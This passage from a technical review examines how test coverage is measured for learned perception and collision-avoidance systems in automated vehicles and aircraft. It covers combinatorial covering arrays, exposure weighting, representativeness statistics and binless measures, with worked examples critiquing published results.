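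Suppose a car brakes for a pedestrian when the network's confidence is at least 0.50. In good conditions the confidence is 0.90, and each of seven adverse conditions, such as rain, a low sun, a dirty lens or dark clothing, lowers it by 0.06. The car still brakes with any six of them, when the confidence is 0.54, but not with all seven, when it is 0.48.

A team can reach 100% six-way coverage and still miss a failure that occurs only when seven adverse conditions are all present. Each condition is either present or absent, so there are 128 full combinations. Suppose the team tests the 64 in which an even number of conditions are present. These tests include all 64 combinations of any six conditions, because the team can add or leave out the seventh to make the total even. But seven is odd, so the team never tests all seven conditions together, and every test passes.

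The team would have noticed the problem if it had recorded the confidence as well as whether the car braked. Confidence falls from 0.90 with no adverse conditions to 0.78 with two, 0.66 with four and 0.54 with six. This trend suggests that a seventh condition would lower it to about 0.48.

The number of factors in a failure also depends on how the team defines its attributes. Glare may need three factors if the attributes are sun elevation, the car's heading relative to the sun, and road gradient, but it needs only one if the team records the angle between the sun and the camera's line of sight. NIST describes the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 as a combination of four factors, including a white truck and a bright sky, but a team that listed "contrast with the background" would have counted at least one fewer. A limit of six factors for one list of attributes may therefore not hold for another.

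The interaction rule may still hold for some learned perception systems. A team can check its own system by taking each failing test and changing one condition at a time to a harmless bin. If the test then passes, the failure needed that condition. In the example with seven adverse conditions, each of the seven changes would make the car brake, so the team would learn that six-way coverage wasn't enough. If nearly all the failures it finds need only two or three conditions, it has some evidence for a lower *t*. That evidence is limited because tests that cover only pairs are more likely to find failures that need few conditions. The team should therefore include some random or deliberately extreme tests.

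### Measured test sets

In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei measured the combinatorial coverage of 7,489 tests that engineers had written for spacecraft software. The engineers had used careful analysis and judgement to test normal operation, fault scenarios and performance, and hadn't tried to cover combinations of values. The software had 82 variables, 75 of them with two possible values and none with more than six.

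The tests contained every pair of values for 82% of the pairs of variables, which is the stricter of the two measures described earlier. They contained at least three quarters of the value pairs for about 98% of the pairs of variables. So the average coverage of value pairs was at least 94%, if every pair of variables counts equally.

That figure is less impressive given how few tests are needed to cover every pair of values. By the random-test argument above, 140 well-chosen tests are enough for these variables, if all pairs are possible. The engineers had more than fifty times as many tests and still missed some pairs. According to the 2021 paper by Kuhn and colleagues, they would have needed many more to cover all triples.

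The same paper reports an analysis of tests that engineers at the train manufacturer Bombardier Transportation wrote by hand. On average, the tests covered 78.6% of pairs, 57% of triples, 40.2% of four-way combinations, 20.2% of five-way combinations and 13% of six-way combinations. Anyone who relies on the six-factor limit needs the six-way figure, and pair coverage gives little idea of how low that figure is.

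Gladisch and colleagues measured pair coverage for images. They started with a scenario in which a child crosses the road at a junction, and listed ten attributes, including time of day, haze, rain, road surface and the pedestrian's contrast with the background. The attributes had 11,520 possible combinations, and 9,216 remained after the researchers excluded those they considered impossible. The table gives the number of tests that PICT generated.

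| *t* | Combinations to cover | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 321 | 21 |
| 3 | 2,217 | 73 |
| 4 | 9,866 | 210 |
| 5 | 29,600 | 544 |
| 6 | 60,704 | 1,224 |

Even six-way coverage takes only 13% of the 9,216 possible tests. The eight existing scenarios covered 175 of the 321 pairs, or 54.5%. Starting from these, PICT added 15 tests, six fewer than it would have needed without them, for a total of 23.

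They also drew 100 sets of random tests at each size. Sets of 21 tests missed about 28 pairs, covering about 91%. Sets of 50 missed about three, and sets of 100 usually missed none. A team that can accept 91% gains little from a covering array here. The array helps when the team also needs the last few pairs, because random selection then takes nearly five times as many tests.

The researchers then analysed two public datasets of street images. Because the datasets lacked detailed records of weather and other conditions, the researchers used each image's object labels instead. They treated each label, such as "car", "tunnel" or "traffic light", as an attribute with two values, present and absent.

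| Dataset | Images analysed | Labels | Value pairs | Pair coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 2,307 | 34 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
| Cityscapes, validation | 464 | 34 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| AEV | 10,557 | 38 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

Many of the missing pairs in Cityscapes involve labels that never change, such as the one for the recording car. Others are more useful to know about, such as those involving tunnels. The validation images don't contain a tunnel, so developers can't use them to check how a network performs in one. In the AEV dataset, 602 of the 703 pairs of labels have all four value pairs, so coverage is 86% by the stricter measure, compared with 96.4% in the table.

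PICT needed only 13 test descriptions to cover every pair for Cityscapes. Thirteen suitable images would therefore score 100%, while the 2,307 training images score 89.8%. The 13 images would still be a worse test of a pedestrian detector, because they might include only one example of a pedestrian with a car and one without, and the count ignores distance, pose and lighting. Pair coverage is good for finding gaps in a large dataset, but a high score on a small dataset is weak evidence. Cheng and colleagues propose requiring more images per pair, which would reduce this weakness.

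### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Qin and colleagues tested how well different coverage measures predict the share of faults that a test set finds. They used eight open-source programs, including the text-search tool grep, the compression tool gzip and the Linux kernel. For each program they varied either all the settings or the first 40%, 60% or 80% of them, which gave 32 scenarios. They generated more than 270,000 test sets of 2 to 50 tests each, half at random and half so that the tests differed as much as possible.

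They then calculated *R*², the share of the variation in fault detection that a straight-line relation with coverage accounts for. Among the values of *t* from 1 to 6, three-way coverage had the highest average *R*², 0.59. They explain that pair coverage often reaches 100% and then can't distinguish between test sets, while higher values of *t* produce so many combinations that most sets score close to zero. The stricter measure, which counts only groups of variables with every value combination covered, averaged about 0.44.

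*R*² averaged 0.59 but ranged from about 0.01 in one scenario for gzip to 0.95 in one for grep. None of the programs was a learned system, and a team can't know in advance how strong the relation will be for its own system. Larger test sets also cover more combinations and tend to find more faults, so some of the relation may reflect the number of tests. For BusyBox, Drupal and the Linux kernel, the researchers used real faults with known triggering combinations and counted a fault as detected when a test contained one of its combinations, so coverage and detection partly measure the same thing for these three programs.

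Tests of driving functions provide more direct evidence. *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* (Klück, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared covering arrays with random testing and with search-based testing, which uses earlier results to choose new tests. NIST quotes the paper as finding that tests covering all triples found every type of fault on the researchers' list. Search-based and random testing did not do so in every experiment, although all three methods could reveal faulty behaviour. This supports covering triples for such functions, but finding one example of each type is easier than finding every fault. A covering array also spreads its tests across the whole list of conditions, while a search may keep returning to one kind of failure.

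Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, describe two sets of satellite images used to train networks to recognise aircraft. A model trained on the larger set (21,151 images) lost accuracy on the smaller one (10,849 images), but a model trained on the smaller set lost none on the larger. They explain this by measuring how many combinations in the new data are missing from the training data, which depends on which set the model was trained on. The explanation is plausible, since a network may well perform worse on combinations it has never seen, but it is based on a single pair of datasets that may also have differed in other ways. A developer could test it by adding images of the missing combinations to the larger set and, for comparison, adding the same number of images of combinations it already contains to a separate copy. If the missing combinations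 caused the loss, only the first addition should restore most of the accuracy.

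## Removing and weighting combinations

A covering array reduces the number of tests without changing the list of required combinations. A team can also shorten the list by merging attributes or by removing cells it considers impossible, harmless or too rare to matter, but each of these steps needs its own evidence.

### Merging attributes and splitting the domain

Merging is safest when two attributes affect the system through the same physical quantity. For example, six bins of sun elevation and eight of the car's heading relative to the sun make 48 combinations. If glare is the only concern, six bins of the angle between the sun and the camera's line of sight can replace all 48. The team then loses track of anything else that depends on the sun's elevation, such as the length of shadows.

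Without such a quantity, merging can hide a difference that matters. If a team merges precipitation type and intensity, as in the earlier example from Stefani and colleagues, one run in heavy rain fills the bin for heavy precipitation and nobody has to test heavy snow. The temporary finer bins that Stefani and colleagues recommend would show whether the car behaves differently in heavy rain and heavy snow.

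Splitting the domain can also shorten the list if each part needs fewer attributes. Stefani and colleagues describe work by Schäfer and Cichon, who divide an ODD into "micro-ODDs" and build the argument for completeness from these smaller parts. If every part still needs all the attributes, the total stays the same, since two halves of 72 cells still make 144. Ten attributes with five bins each make 9,765,625 cells, but if motorways need only seven of the attributes and city streets eight, the two parts have 468,750 cells in total. The team then has to show that the attributes it left out of each part have no effect there. Pedestrians, for example, are rare on motorways but can still matter there, because people sometimes walk along them after a breakdown.

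### Evidence for removing a cell

The strongest reason to remove a cell is a physical law, such as the one that rules out a high sun in Tromsø. Stefani and colleagues call such a relationship deterministic, because a formula gives the exact limit. They call a relationship stochastic if the team has to estimate it from data, in which case it can show only that a combination is unlikely.

An earlier example relied on the assumption that clouds bringing rain above 5 mm/h hide a low sun. If the team turns this assumption into a constraint and removes the 18 cells with rain above 5 mm/h and the sun below 10 degrees, the number of required cells falls from 144 to 126, and the number of required pairs falls from 84 to 81.

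But a low sun can shine in under the edge of a shower cloud. Rainbows, which form only when direct sunlight reaches falling drops, show that rain and sunshine can occur close together. A driver heading towards the sun then faces glare from both the sky and the wet road. The constraint also removes more than the team intended, because the attribute is the sun's elevation, not whether the sun is visible. Heavy rain on a dark winter morning is not unusual, and it belongs to the same 18 cells.

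Driving records can't prove that a combination is impossible. If it is absent from 1,000 independent drives, the team can be 95% confident only that it occurs in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 drives. In a fleet that makes a million drives a year, it could still occur in up to 3,000 drives a year.

Removing a cell as harmless raises the same problem as setting bin widths by criticality, because the team has to judge the danger before testing. Stefani and colleagues allow the team to test less critical combinations more sparsely instead of removing them. Rare cells are a different case, because everyone agrees that they are real and may be dangerous. Stefani and colleagues accept removing cells for being unlikely only if the certification authority agrees. If the authority requires every cell, however unlikely, a statistical model of the conditions doesn't shorten the list, but it can help the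 team decide which cells to test first.

### From 55 million cells to 76,416

The aircraft collision avoidance study by Stefani and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its 55,296,000 cells, is an example of these choices. The experimental system, VerticalCAS, uses neural networks to advise a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes close. Its five variables are the altitude difference between the two aircraft, each aircraft's vertical rate, the time until they are closest, and the system's previous advice.

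| Step | Required cells | Filled cells | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 | not reported | not reported |
| One bin each for the intruder's vertical rate and the previous advice | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| Altitude limit added | 152,832 | not reported | not reported |
| Cells with the aircraft moving apart removed | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

Applying Stefani and colleagues' altitude limit to the midpoint of each cell gives 152,832. They don't report this figure, but the same method reproduces their final count exactly.

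The limit comes from asking how far apart in altitude the aircraft can be and still come into conflict. Let *h* be the altitude difference in feet and τ the number of seconds until the aircraft are closest. The researchers count a vertical separation of less than 100 feet at that moment as a conflict. The intruder flies level, and the system's own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. In τ seconds it can therefore close a gap of at most 53.3τ feet. A conflict is possible only if what remains is no more than 100 feet:

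|*h*| − 53.3τ ≤ 100, so |*h*| ≤ 100 + 53.3τ

With 10 seconds left, altitude differences above 633 feet can no longer lead to a conflict, so the researchers removed the cells above that limit. With about 26 seconds left, the limit is 1,500 feet, the edge of the ODD. With more time than that, every altitude difference in the ODD can still lead to a conflict.

The last step halved the count by removing every cell in which the aircraft's own motion takes it away from the intruder's altitude, either below the intruder and descending or above it and climbing. The altitude limit accounts for about a third of the 115,584 cells that the two constraints removed.

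Coverage fell because the simulations had filled a slightly larger share of the removed cells than of the rest. The constraints removed 60% of all cells but 69% of the filled ones. The simulated aircraft began their avoidance manoeuvres about 30 seconds before the closest approach, so many later rows probably show aircraft already moving apart. Less work remains despite the lower percentage, since the number of empty cells fell from 185,545 to 74,415.

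### Whether the removed cells were harmless

Stefani and colleagues say that "no safety-relevant combination is discarded". Their own numbers contradict this in several places.

Rounding causes the smallest problem. The limit passes through some cells, and testing only the midpoint removes some that lie partly inside it. Suppose the aircraft are 940 feet apart with 15.9 seconds left, closing at 3,200 feet per minute. They end 92 feet apart, which is a conflict, but their cell is removed because its midpoint is above the limit. Keeping every cell that lies partly inside the limit would give 77,504 cells, or 1,088 more.

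The rule about aircraft moving apart is weaker than the altitude limit. If the aircraft is 50 feet below the intruder and descending at 100 feet per minute with 5 seconds left, it ends only 58 feet below, even though it was moving away. Calculations at the midpoints give the same result for 474 of the removed cells.

An aircraft can also reverse direction. Suppose it is 200 feet below the intruder with 30 seconds left. It descends at 500 feet per minute for 5 seconds, then climbs at the same rate for the remaining 25. If we ignore the time it takes to change direction, it ends 33 feet below the intruder. A faulty network could cause this by telling a pilot who is already descending safely to climb. That is one of the worst mistakes a collision-avoidance system can make, and the reduced list doesn't require a test for it.

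Keeping every cell from which a conflict is physically reachable, including by a change of direction, would have left 155,008 cells, a reduction of 19% instead of 60%.

Even this count depends on the intruder flying level. The ODD in the paper lists intruder climb and descent rates of up to 3,200 feet per minute, but the simulations didn't vary them. If both aircraft can manoeuvre, they can close at twice the speed, and the limit at 10 seconds rises from 633 to 1,167 feet. Stefani and colleagues give this adjustment. The 633-foot limit is sound for their simulations but not for the full ODD. The rule about aircraft moving apart also fails when the intruder can climb or descend, because an intruder descending at 2,000 feet per minute will catch up with an aircraft below it that is descending at 500.

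Putting all nine possible values of the previous advice in a single bin may hide another gap, because one data point with any of those values fills the cell. If one network receives the previous advice as an input, the team has at least run that network in every filled cell, though perhaps never with some of the nine values. If each value has its own network, the team could report 100% coverage without running eight of the nine networks. Anyone judging the figure should find out which design the developers used. Separate networks each need their own count, for a total of 9 × 76,416 = 687,744 cells.

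### Weighting cells by exposure

Instead of removing rare cells, a team can keep them all and give them different weights:

weighted coverage = total weight of the filled cells ÷ total weight of all required cells

Equal weights give ordinary full-combination coverage. Weighting each cell by its exposure (the share of real driving that takes place in it) gives the share of real driving that falls in tested cells.

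Suppose 30 of the 144 cells in the running example account for 95% of the driving, and the team has data in only those 30. Coverage is 21% by count (30 ÷ 144) and 95% by exposure. An engineer can use the first figure to see how much of the list the team has tried, while an operator can use the second to see how much of the car's driving will take place in combinations the team has tried at least once.

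Neither figure measures risk. Suppose the car fails once per 100,000 hours in the 30 common cells and once per 100 hours in the other 114. In 100,000 hours of driving, it fails about once during the 95,000 hours it spends in the common cells and about 50 times during the 5,000 hours it spends in the rare ones. The 5% of driving that the team never tested therefore accounts for 98% of the failures.

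A team can multiply each cell's exposure by a criticality weight, which represents how bad or how likely a failure in that cell would be. The result then depends heavily on the weights someone chooses.

| Weight of each cell | Coverage from the same data |
|---|---|
| Equal | 21% |
| Exposure | 95% |
| Exposure, multiplied by 10 in the 114 rare cells | 66% |
| Exposure, multiplied by 100 in the 114 rare cells | 16% |

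The team should therefore set the weights before it sees the result and publish the unweighted figure next to the weighted one.

### Finding the exposures

Exposure weights for the running example require 144 probabilities. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* suggests a way to avoid estimating each one directly. The team specifies how often each bin of each attribute occurs, which takes only 16 numbers here, and describes how the attributes depend on each other. For example, drivers slow down in heavy rain, so heavy rain and high speed occur together less often than they would if they were independent. Software then calculates the probability of every combination.

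*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* offers a method for cells with little or no data. The team first writes down the share *y* that it expects for a cell. It also decides how many observations this expectation is worth, *n*₀. If *k* of *n* actual observations then fall in the cell, the estimate is

(*n*₀ × *y* + *k*) ÷ (*n*₀ + *n*)

Because nobody knows the right value of *n*₀, the paper uses a range, from 5 to 20 in its example. Suppose the team expected a cell to have a 1% share, but none of 100 observations fell in it. The estimated share is then 0.05% with *n*₀ = 5 and 0.17% with *n*₀ = 20. A combination that the team hasn't yet seen therefore keeps some weight, and the range shows how much the estimate depends on judgement.

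### Coverage as an area under a distribution

Exposure can also be calculated without a fixed grid. Weissensteiner, Stettinger and colleagues (2023), in *Operational Design Domain-Driven Coverage for the Safety Argumentation of Automated Vehicles*, define coverage from the probability distributions of the parameters in a driving scenario. Two of them explain the method further in a later paper. As Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, describe it, each test value represents a section of the parameter's range, from *a* to *b*. Its contribution to coverage is the area under the probability density *f* over that section:

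contribution = ∫ *f*(*x*) d*x*, from *a* to *b*

If rain follows the exponential distribution used earlier, with a mean of 2 mm/h, the range from 0 to 5 mm/h has a probability of 92%. A single test at 2 mm/h that represents this range therefore contributes 92% to coverage when bins are weighted by probability, but 25% when the four bins are counted equally.

This definition has a loophole, because one test that represents the whole range contributes 100%. Weissensteiner and Stettinger describe two developers who both claim total or nearly total coverage, although one has tested much more finely than the other. They therefore add a second figure, the average variance within the sections, weighted by how often each section occurs. For a parameter spread evenly from 0 to 1 and divided into *j* equal sections, the variance within each is 1/(12*j*²), so doubling the number of tests cuts the variance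 to a quarter.

They choose the test values with k-means clustering, which groups nearby values so that the variance within each group is small, and then adjust the groups to keep the variance within set bounds. They tried this on two scenarios at one road junction, using recorded traffic to estimate the distributions of speed, heading, lateral position and starting delay. For the same weighted variance, they needed 83.23% fewer tests in one scenario and 75.89% fewer in the other than under the assumption that every value was equally likely.

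Most of this saving comes from spacing tests closely where traffic is common and widely where it is rare. This spacing has the same weakness for safety testing as equal-frequency bins. The saving also depends on having the right distribution, and Weissensteiner and Stettinger note that a growing number of automated vehicles could change that distribution.

They also suggest an acceptance rule that combines the two figures and requires higher coverage when testing is coarser. In their example, a "residual risk" of 0.02 requires coverage of at least 93.3%. The term is misleading because the number measures how widely values vary around the tested ones, not the chance of an accident. They describe the rule as a simplified illustration and acknowledge that variance is a weak measure of risk.

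### Completeness against representativeness

European aviation guidance asks for data that are both complete, meaning they reach all required parts of the domain, and representative, meaning they follow the domain's stated distribution. A small data set usually can't be both.

The running example shows why. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares in each cell. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the team has data only in the 30 common cells, in the same proportions as real driving, the distance from real driving is 0.05, although 114 cells are empty. If it makes one run in each of the 144 cells, coverage is 100%, but the 30 common cells hold 21% of the runs instead of 95%, so the distance is at least 0.74.

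Developers often choose unrepresentative data deliberately. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, the test designer gives adverse weather 1.4 times its normal weight and night-time 1.25 times, so that the tests include enough difficult conditions.

In their paper on single attributes, Stefani and colleagues recommend checking representativeness before completeness, because adding data to correct the distribution changes which combinations the data contain. This reasoning better supports the opposite order. Adding data can't empty a filled cell, but filling empty cells changes the distribution, so the team has to check the distribution again afterwards. The change may be small in a large data set. In the VerticalCAS study, adding one row for each of the 74,415 empty cells would increase the 1.97 million rows by less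 than 4%.

### Why the chi-squared test failed

To measure representativeness, Stefani and colleagues first tried the chi-squared test, a standard way to check whether data fit an expected distribution. For each bin it compares the observed number of data points with the expected number:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

If the proportions in the data differ from the target by a fixed amount, χ² grows in proportion to the number of data points. Suppose a target puts half the data in each of two bins, and the data split 50.2% to 49.8%. With 1,000 data points, χ² is 0.016, far below the usual rejection threshold of 3.84. With 1.97 million, it is about 32, so the test rejects the fit to the target because of the same trivial difference.

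This happened with the time remaining until the aircraft are closest. The researchers had chosen this variable because its distribution almost exactly matched the uniform one they expected, but the test rejected a uniform distribution for every number of bins they tried. They attribute this to the size of the data set. Another likely cause is that the test requires independent data points, and these rows are not independent.

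They replaced the test with two other measures. One is Cramér's V, which they calculate as √(χ² ÷ *n*), where *n* is the number of data points, so that the result no longer grows with *n*. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ *P* × ln(*P* ÷ *Q*)

Here *P* is the target share of each bin and *Q* is the observed share. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions match. The researchers rate values below 0.05 as excellent, 0.05 to 0.15 as good, and 0.5 or more as a fail.

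An empty bin makes the divergence infinite, because *Q* is zero there. Stefani and colleagues avoid this by giving every empty bin a share of one in a million, but the result then depends on that share and on the number of bins. Suppose the target is uniform and the data match it except for a gap that covers 1% of the range.

| Bins | KL divergence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0005 | Excellent |
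| 100 | 0.082 | Good |
| 1,000 | 0.059 | Good |

With 10 bins, the gap is narrower than a bin and almost disappears. With 100 bins, it leaves one bin empty. With 1,000 bins, it leaves ten empty, and each gets its own value of one in a million, so the divergence falls again. Stefani and colleagues show how Cramér's V changes with the number of bins, but not how the KL divergence does.

Altitude difference shows that real data can score well on completeness and badly on representativeness. The simulations filled 89.65% of its bins, but the KL divergence was 1.0382, a clear fail. Most of the data lay within 500 feet of the intruder's altitude, whereas the target distribution spread broadly across 2,800 feet either way. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that the target, which they chose by expert judgement, may be wrong, since real encounters probably cluster at small altitude differences.

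The same altitude data was rated good on Cramér's V, with a value of 0.1682, but this rating is doubtful. Under the published formula, a value that low means at most about 8% of the data lies in the wrong bins, which is hard to reconcile with data so much more concentrated than the target. The value for the time until closest approach, 0.0013, is also too low. With 1.97 million rows, it gives a χ² of about 3, so the data would have easily passed the test it failed. The published values may include an extra division by the number of bins.

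### Reweighting test results

A team that has filled every cell can still estimate performance in ordinary driving by weighting the results instead of the coverage. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* illustrates this with a system that tells dogs from cats. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy a German customer should expect is

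4/7 × 95% + 3/7 × 85% = 90.7%

Both testers could have reached this figure by applying the same weights to their results. For driving, the team would multiply the pass rate in each cell by the cell's exposure and add up the products. This works only if every cell with some exposure contains a test, which is a good reason to aim for completeness first.

Reweighting reduces precision. The first tester's result for dogs depends on only 100 images but gets 43% of the weight. The standard error of the weighted accuracy is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 images in the right proportions.

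A weighted average can also hide a group for which the system works badly. The same paper describes a requirement that a train's detection system miss at most 1 in 100 million people on the track. Suppose it misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 1 in 50 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about 1 in 100 million, which appears to meet the requirement even though the system misses people with dark skin twice as often as allowed. The paper's remedy is to apply the limit to each group separately. A team testing a car can do the same for conditions, for instance by setting a minimum pass rate for driving into a low sun, however small its share of the driving.

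## Measuring coverage without bins

Bins cause problems because someone has to divide each continuous range into pieces. Coverage can also be calculated without bins by treating each listed attribute as an axis. Each test is then a point, the ODD is a box, and coverage depends on how well the points fill the box.

Hirschle, Kirov and colleagues examined three such measures in *Coverage-Driven Synthetic Data Generation for Machine Learning Assurance* (2024): a convex hull, a ball around each test and a density estimate. Stefani and colleagues summarise their findings. The examples below rescale each attribute of the running example to run from 0 to 1, which turns the ODD into a cube with sides of length 1.

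### The convex hull

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them all and has no dents. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins. Coverage is the hull's volume divided by the volume of the ODD.

Suppose the team makes eight runs at the corners of the box, one for each combination of no rain or 20 mm/h, the sun on the horizon or at 60 degrees, and standstill or 120 km/h. The hull of these eight points is the whole box, so coverage is 100% although none of the runs is inside it. The 144 midpoint runs, one in every cell, give only 52% because their hull ends at the outermost midpoints. The team's first six runs give 0%. In each, the speed in km/h happened to be twice the sun's elevation in degrees, so all six points lie in one plane and their hull has no volume.

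The hull has no setting that corresponds to bin width. It counts everything between the tests as tested, however far apart they are. As a result, Stefani and colleagues report, new tests inside the hull don't change the score. After the eight corner runs, no further test could change it. The hull also becomes slow to compute, since with ten attributes the number of its faces can grow with the fifth power of the number of tests.

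Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, measured how much a hull wrongly includes. To derive an ODD from recorded data, they used aircraft collision avoidance as an example and left one region out of the records. The hull of the remaining data contained 54.7% of the points they checked in the missing region. Their method, which places a smooth bump around each data point, included 4.2% of them, or 0.55% once they had specified which points to exclude.

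An overall score can hide such an error. On a ring-shaped test domain, they scored each estimate by dividing the area it shared with the true region by the total area covered by either. The hull scored 0.898 and their method 0.892, even though the hull had filled in the hole.

### A ball around each test

A second approach counts only conditions close to a test. The team chooses a radius *r* and calculates

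coverage = volume of the ODD within distance *r* of at least one test ÷ volume of the ODD

Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2020) study this share for cubes with many dimensions in *Non-lattice covering and quanitization of high dimensional sets*. The radius replaces bin width and affects the share just as much. The table shows the result for the eight corner runs.

| Radius | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4% |
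| 0.25 | 6.5% |
| 0.50 | 52% |
| 0.87 | 100% |

With a radius of 0.25, a run covers conditions that differ from its own by up to 5 mm/h of rain, 15 degrees of sun elevation or 30 km/h of speed, if only one of the three differs. The measure therefore relies on the same assumption as binning, that the car behaves similarly throughout the region around a test. But it has no bin edges, so runs at 19 and 21 km/h count as close together even where an edge at 20 km/h would have separated them.

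The calculation has to count overlapping balls only once. A ball of radius 0.25 fills 6.5% of the cube, so if the team repeats the same run 16 times and adds up the volumes, it gets 105% coverage. Stefani and colleagues report that the version Hirschle and colleagues examined could exceed 100% in this way.

The team avoids the error by drawing 10,000 random conditions from the ODD and counting how many lie within *r* of a test. The estimate's standard error is at most half a percentage point, whatever the number of attributes. Noonan and Zhigljavsky point out that this kind of estimate is straightforward, while checking that the balls cover every point is practically impossible when there are many dimensions.

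A team can also raise its coverage by moving tests away from the limits, which is a weakness for safety. A ball centred on a corner of the box has only an eighth of its volume inside it when there are three attributes, and only 1/1,024 when there are ten. Noonan and Zhigljavsky found that pulling the points towards the centre improved the covered share, and that the effect grew with the number of dimensions. The heaviest rain, the lowest sun and the highest speed are all at the limits, where a team would usually want more tests.

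### Density estimates

A kernel density estimate replaces each ball with a smooth bump, called a kernel, that is highest at the test and fades with distance. The density at a condition *x* is the average height of the bumps there:

density(*x*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *K*(*x* − *x*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the position of test *i*, *n* is the number of tests and *K* is the shape of the bump. The bump's width, called the bandwidth, determines what counts as a gap. Suppose the team has one run at 40 km/h and one at 80 km/h, and uses bell-shaped kernels.

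| Bandwidth (km/h) | Density at 60 km/h, as a share of the density at 40 km/h |
|---|---|
| 5 | below 0.1% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 20 | 107% |

With the narrowest kernel, the estimate has an obvious gap at 60 km/h, a speed the team didn't test. With the widest kernel, the estimate is higher at 60 km/h than at the two speeds the team tested.

To turn the density into a percentage, the team also needs a cutoff above which a condition counts as covered. With a fixed cutoff, adding tests in one part of the ODD can lower coverage in another, because the density is an average over all tests. If the team has 100 runs and adds 900 in a distant part of the ODD, the density around the first 100 falls to about a tenth of its previous value, and some conditions there may drop below the cutoff.

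Christensen and colleagues avoid this by combining the bumps differently. Each data point *i* contributes a value αᵢ that is 1 at its own position and falls towards 0 with distance, and the combined value is

α = 1 − (1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × … × (1 − α*ₙ*)

As long as the widths stay fixed, extra tests can't lower α. However, many distant tests can add up to a high value. For example, ten tests almost two kernel widths away contribute 0.2 each and together give 0.89. Christensen and colleagues merge repeated records before placing the kernels, so that a long recording of one situation doesn't count as broad support.

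They derive the kernel width from the data. The widest kernels extend √(ln *N*) times the median distance between neighbouring points, where *N* is the number of points. This makes sense for deriving an ODD from dense records, but it would be a poor way to judge tests because sparse tests get wide kernels. Under this rule, the eight corner runs give the untested centre of the cube a value above 0.9999. Christensen and colleagues calculated cutoffs of about 0.99 for their aircraft data, so the centre would count as covered.

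The choice of width mattered in their experiments too. In an artificial domain with five attributes and sparse data, the region produced by the standard width overlapped the true domain by at most 2.9% of the two combined. With a width of one median gap, the overlap was as high as 59% at the same cutoff.

According to Stefani and colleagues, a density-based method looked the most promising of those Hirschle and colleagues tried, because it scaled better to many attributes and could show where the data were thin. The second advantage is more useful to a test team, since a map of thin regions doesn't require a cutoff.

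### Dispersion and discrepancy

Mathematicians have two measures that need neither a radius nor a bandwidth. Dispersion is the distance from the worst-placed condition in the domain to its nearest test:

dispersion = max over *x* of ( min over *i* of |*x* − *x*ᵢ| )

Dispersion is also the smallest radius at which balls around the tests cover the whole domain, which is why Noonan and Zhigljavsky call it the covering radius. *A lower bound for the dispersion on the torus* (2015) credits Hlawka with originally defining dispersion as the radius of the largest empty ball. Some later work, including that paper, uses the volume of the largest empty box instead.

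Discrepancy compares the share of tests in a box with the box's share of the domain. It is the largest mismatch over all boxes *B* whose sides are parallel to the axes:

discrepancy = max over *B* of | (tests in *B* ÷ *n*) − volume of *B* |

An empty box has a mismatch equal to its volume, so discrepancy is at least the volume of the largest empty box. Lower values are better for both measures.

| Tests | Full-combination coverage | Convex hull | Dispersion | Discrepancy |
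|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six runs | 4.2% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Eight corner runs | 5.6% | 100% | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 144 midpoint runs | 100% | 52% | 0.17 | 0.48 |

The corner runs have the worst possible discrepancy because a box just inside the limits contains almost all the volume but none of the runs. Their dispersion is also high because the centre of the cube is 0.87 from every corner.

The 144 midpoint runs have low dispersion, but their discrepancy is hardly better than that of the six runs. The box spanning the outermost midpoints contains 52% of the volume and 100% of the tests, a mismatch of 0.48. Discrepancy measures how evenly the tests are spread, and a team looking for gaps cares more about dispersion.

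Discrepancy also becomes less sensitive to gaps as attributes are added. With ten attributes, a box that spans half of every range has only 1/1,024 of the volume, so the mismatch there is less than 0.001 even if the team leaves the box empty. That box could contain every condition that combines heavy rain, high speed, poor visibility and seven other difficulties.

Dispersion is more directly connected to safety. Every condition lies within one dispersion of a test, so if the car passes every test with a margin of more than *L* × dispersion, it would pass everywhere in the domain. Here *L* is the earlier Lipschitz constant, now per unit of distance. As before, nobody knows *L* for a learned system.

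### The growth remains

None of these measures avoids the growth that makes full grids impossible to fill. A ball of radius *r* in *d* dimensions has volume *V_d* × *r*^*d*, where *V_d* is the volume of a ball with radius 1:

*V_d* = π^(*d*/2) ÷ Γ(*d*/2 + 1)

(Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.) To cover a cube of volume 1, the balls' volumes must add up to at least 1, so

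*n* ≥ 1 ÷ (*V_d* × *r*^*d*)

*Coverage-Based Designs Improve Sample Mining and Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Muniraju, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2018) uses the same relation to calculate a radius from a given number of points. With *r* = 0.25, the relation gives the minimum numbers of points in the second column below.

| Attributes | Tests needed, at least | Tests in a regular grid that is certainly enough |
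|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 64 |
| 5 | 195 | 3,125 |
| 10 | about 411,000 | about 282 million |
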